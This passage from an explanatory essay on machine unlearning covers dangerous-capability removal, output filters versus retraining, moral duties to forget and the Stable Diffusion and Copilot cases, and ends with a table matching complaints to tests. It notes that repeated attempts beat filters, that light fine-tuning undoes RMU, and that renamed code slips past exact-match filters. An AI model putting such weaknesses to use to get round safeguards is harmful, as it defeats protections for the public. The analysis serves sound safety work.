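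Suppose making a poison takes five steps, and a different set of forty ordinary textbooks explains each step. None of the 200 books would look dangerous to someone compiling a forget set. To make the model forget even one step, the developer would have to remove all forty books that explain it, since removing 90 per cent would still leave four. This problem is worse than the one in corrective unlearning, because the missed examples here are useful textbooks, whereas there they are at least all corrupted.

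Whether an answer is dangerous also depends on what the user already knows. In one of Bogen and colleagues' examples, someone already has a recipe and only needs the model to explain its finer points. In another, the user is missing only one reaction, which many chemists use for innocent purposes. Describing that reaction is harmless in most conversations but dangerous in this one, so neither the training data nor the output looks wrong in isolation.

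A safety test should therefore measure how much help the model adds. Suppose that in a trial with a harmless substitute task, 2 per cent of novices succeed with a search engine, 10 per cent with the original model and 3 per cent with the model after unlearning. The original model adds eight percentage points to the success rate with a search engine, and the unlearned model adds one. A multiple-choice test such as WMDP can't measure this, because it scores the model's answers to questions about the topic, not what a particular person could do with its help.

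Suppression can be enough when a company runs the model on its own computers, because the company can check prompts and answers, improve its filters after each failure, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. If the filters catch 99 per cent of attempts, and attempts are independent, someone whose account is closed after ten tries has about a 10 per cent chance of getting an answer, compared with 87 per cent for someone who can try 200 times. Much of the protection comes from watching users, which unlearning doesn't do.

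A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up most of these defences. Bogen and colleagues note that such a model can't enforce filters on its own. Whoever builds a service with it has to add them, and an attacker won't. Anyone can also train the model further, and training on a handful of unrelated texts can undo most of RMU's effect. The dangerous ability itself therefore has to be missing from these models, or at least be as hard to restore as to teach from scratch. Filtering the data before training comes closest to this.

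Even then, a capable model remains useful for many purposes its developer can't foresee. Bogen and colleagues borrow a phrase from the computer scientist Ed Felten, the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer", for the hope of building a machine that does everything except one forbidden thing. The fallacy is a good reason to distrust guarantees, but not a reason to give up on making a few of the most dangerous projects much harder, which may be all a safety team needs.

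### Three modes of forgetting

The law is unsettled, so it helps to ask what a company morally owes Dorian. Aslam and colleagues distinguish three modes of forgetting, and connect each to a kind of unlearning:

1. Someone never knew a thing, or has forgotten it so completely that it is as if she never had. This corresponds to retraining from scratch.
2. Someone knew it and has forgotten it imperfectly, so that it might come back. This corresponds to approximate unlearning.
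3. Someone knows it and chooses not to act on it. This corresponds to filters and refusals.

They draw on philosophical work about when ignorance is good. Some philosophers argue that lacking certain knowledge, or holding certain false beliefs, can leave a person better off as a thinker overall. Rima Basu argues that forgetting can be a moral duty when remembering would unjustly fix someone's identity or standing. People expunge juvenile criminal records for this reason, and friends let each other's old misdeeds fade. This duty would protect a man who really did commit fraud thirty years ago. Dorian has a stronger claim, because he isn't asking anyone to forget something true.

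The modes apply to a piece of information, but retraining removes documents. Because of the two articles, a company that promised Dorian the first mode would have to say whether it meant the posts or the charge.

Aslam and colleagues decide which mode people can demand using the principle that *ought implies can*, meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. It would be unreasonable to demand that a friend exactly forget an embarrassing evening, because human memory doesn't allow it. Companies can retrain models, so the same kind of demand may be legitimate when made of a company.

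Aslam and colleagues' main example is Stable Diffusion. Version 1.5 was trained on LAION-5B, a huge collection of pictures from the web that included a lot of explicit material. For version 2.0, Stability AI trained a new model after removing much of this material. Artists had also objected that the earlier model imitated their styles, but the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, confirmed that it had not removed their work. Aslam and colleagues conclude that the company could retrain without unwanted pictures but chose to do so only for some of them. Stability AI later let artists opt out of the training data for version 3.0, which Aslam and colleagues say shifts the burden onto the artists.

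The example shows that retraining is possible, but only in special circumstances. Stability AI was already making a new version, so leaving out more pictures would have meant finding them and accepting somewhat lower quality, but would not have required an extra training run. That supports a demand to keep someone's data out of the next model, but it doesn't show that the company could retrain whenever someone complained. The company also couldn't recall version 1.5, which people continued to share after the new version came out.

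The principle also sets only an upper limit on duties. A company doesn't have to do everything it can, and it may owe other people a model that works. Aslam and colleagues say only that stronger forgetting may now be obligatory. They want developers to state which mode they are aiming for and, if it isn't the first, to explain publicly why the complaint doesn't justify the first mode's drawbacks. This would at least prevent a company from presenting a filter as deletion.

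GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes code, illustrates the third mode. It learned from public code, some of it under licences that set conditions for reuse, and users found that it sometimes produced nearly identical passages. GitHub added a filter that blocks exact matches with public code and left the model unchanged. This filter is weak because it would miss a copy in which only a variable name had changed. GitHub later added a feature that shows users where matching code comes from and under which licence. For programmers who only wanted credit, this feature is a better remedy than any kind of unlearning.

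### Can a company wrong someone just by retaining information?

Aslam and colleagues argue that even a perfect filter could leave someone with a legitimate complaint. They imagine a state that collects detailed records of where its citizens go and guarantees that it will never use or share them. The citizens could still object that the state shouldn't have the records.

Most people would probably agree about the state, but the example combines several possible wrongs. If the state encrypted the records and destroyed the only key, the citizens could still complain that it had spied on them, but it is hard to see how keeping the unreadable disk would wrong them further. The original complaint therefore seems to depend partly on the state's power to break its promise. A company that puts a filter in front of an unchanged model has the same power, because it can switch the filter off. A model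 from which nobody can recover the accusation is more like the unreadable disk.

How the state got the information also matters. If officials had kept only newspaper reports about a citizen's public speeches, her complaint would be much weaker. By this measure, a patient whose medical records ended up in a training set has a stronger case than Dorian, whose accusers posted in public. But Dorian can object that the company kept a damaging claim made by anonymous strangers without checking it.

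Finally, suppose the state never revealed the records but used them to decide who could have a passport. It would wrong people without disclosing anything, though it would also break its promise not to use the records. That promise makes sense because a state can keep records without using them. Keeping and using are hard to separate in a language model, because the same weights that encode the accusation also produce Dorian's credit rating. A company can promise that the model will never mention the fraud, but it can't honestly promise that the accusation plays no part in the model's other judgements about him unless it has tested those judgements.

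This is a better argument for the claim by Aslam and colleagues than their own analogy, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Retention can wrong Dorian if the company could still recover the accusation, or if it affects how the model treats him. If neither is true, his remaining complaint is that the company should never have used the posts, and no change to the weights can undo that use.

### Matching claims to targets

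One person can have several of these claims. Dorian, for instance, could object both to the use of the posts and to what the model infers about him.

| Claim | Target | Standard of comparison | Test that would show success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company had no right to train on this data (privacy or copyright) | Data removal | A model retrained without the data | A verified record of the retraining or, for approximate methods, membership inference that finds no difference from retrained models |
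| The model holds something false about a person | Belief removal, with a filter in the meantime | The model's answers about a similar stranger | Reworded questions and indirect tasks, such as rating the person's credit |
| The model reveals a private fact | Output suppression, plus removal from the weights if people can download them | A person whose details the model never saw | Attempts to extract the fact by every means an outsider is reasonably likely to use |
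| The model recites a protected work | Output suppression, plus removal of the memorised passages where courts treat them as a copy | A model never trained on the work | The probability of extracting many different passages, before and after further training if the weights are public |
| A model that the company hosts gives dangerous help | Output suppression and monitoring of users | What the same users can do without the model | Trials with users, and repeated attempts to defeat the filters |
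| A downloadable model gives dangerous help | Absence of the dangerous ability | A model trained on filtered data | The amount of further training needed to restore the ability |
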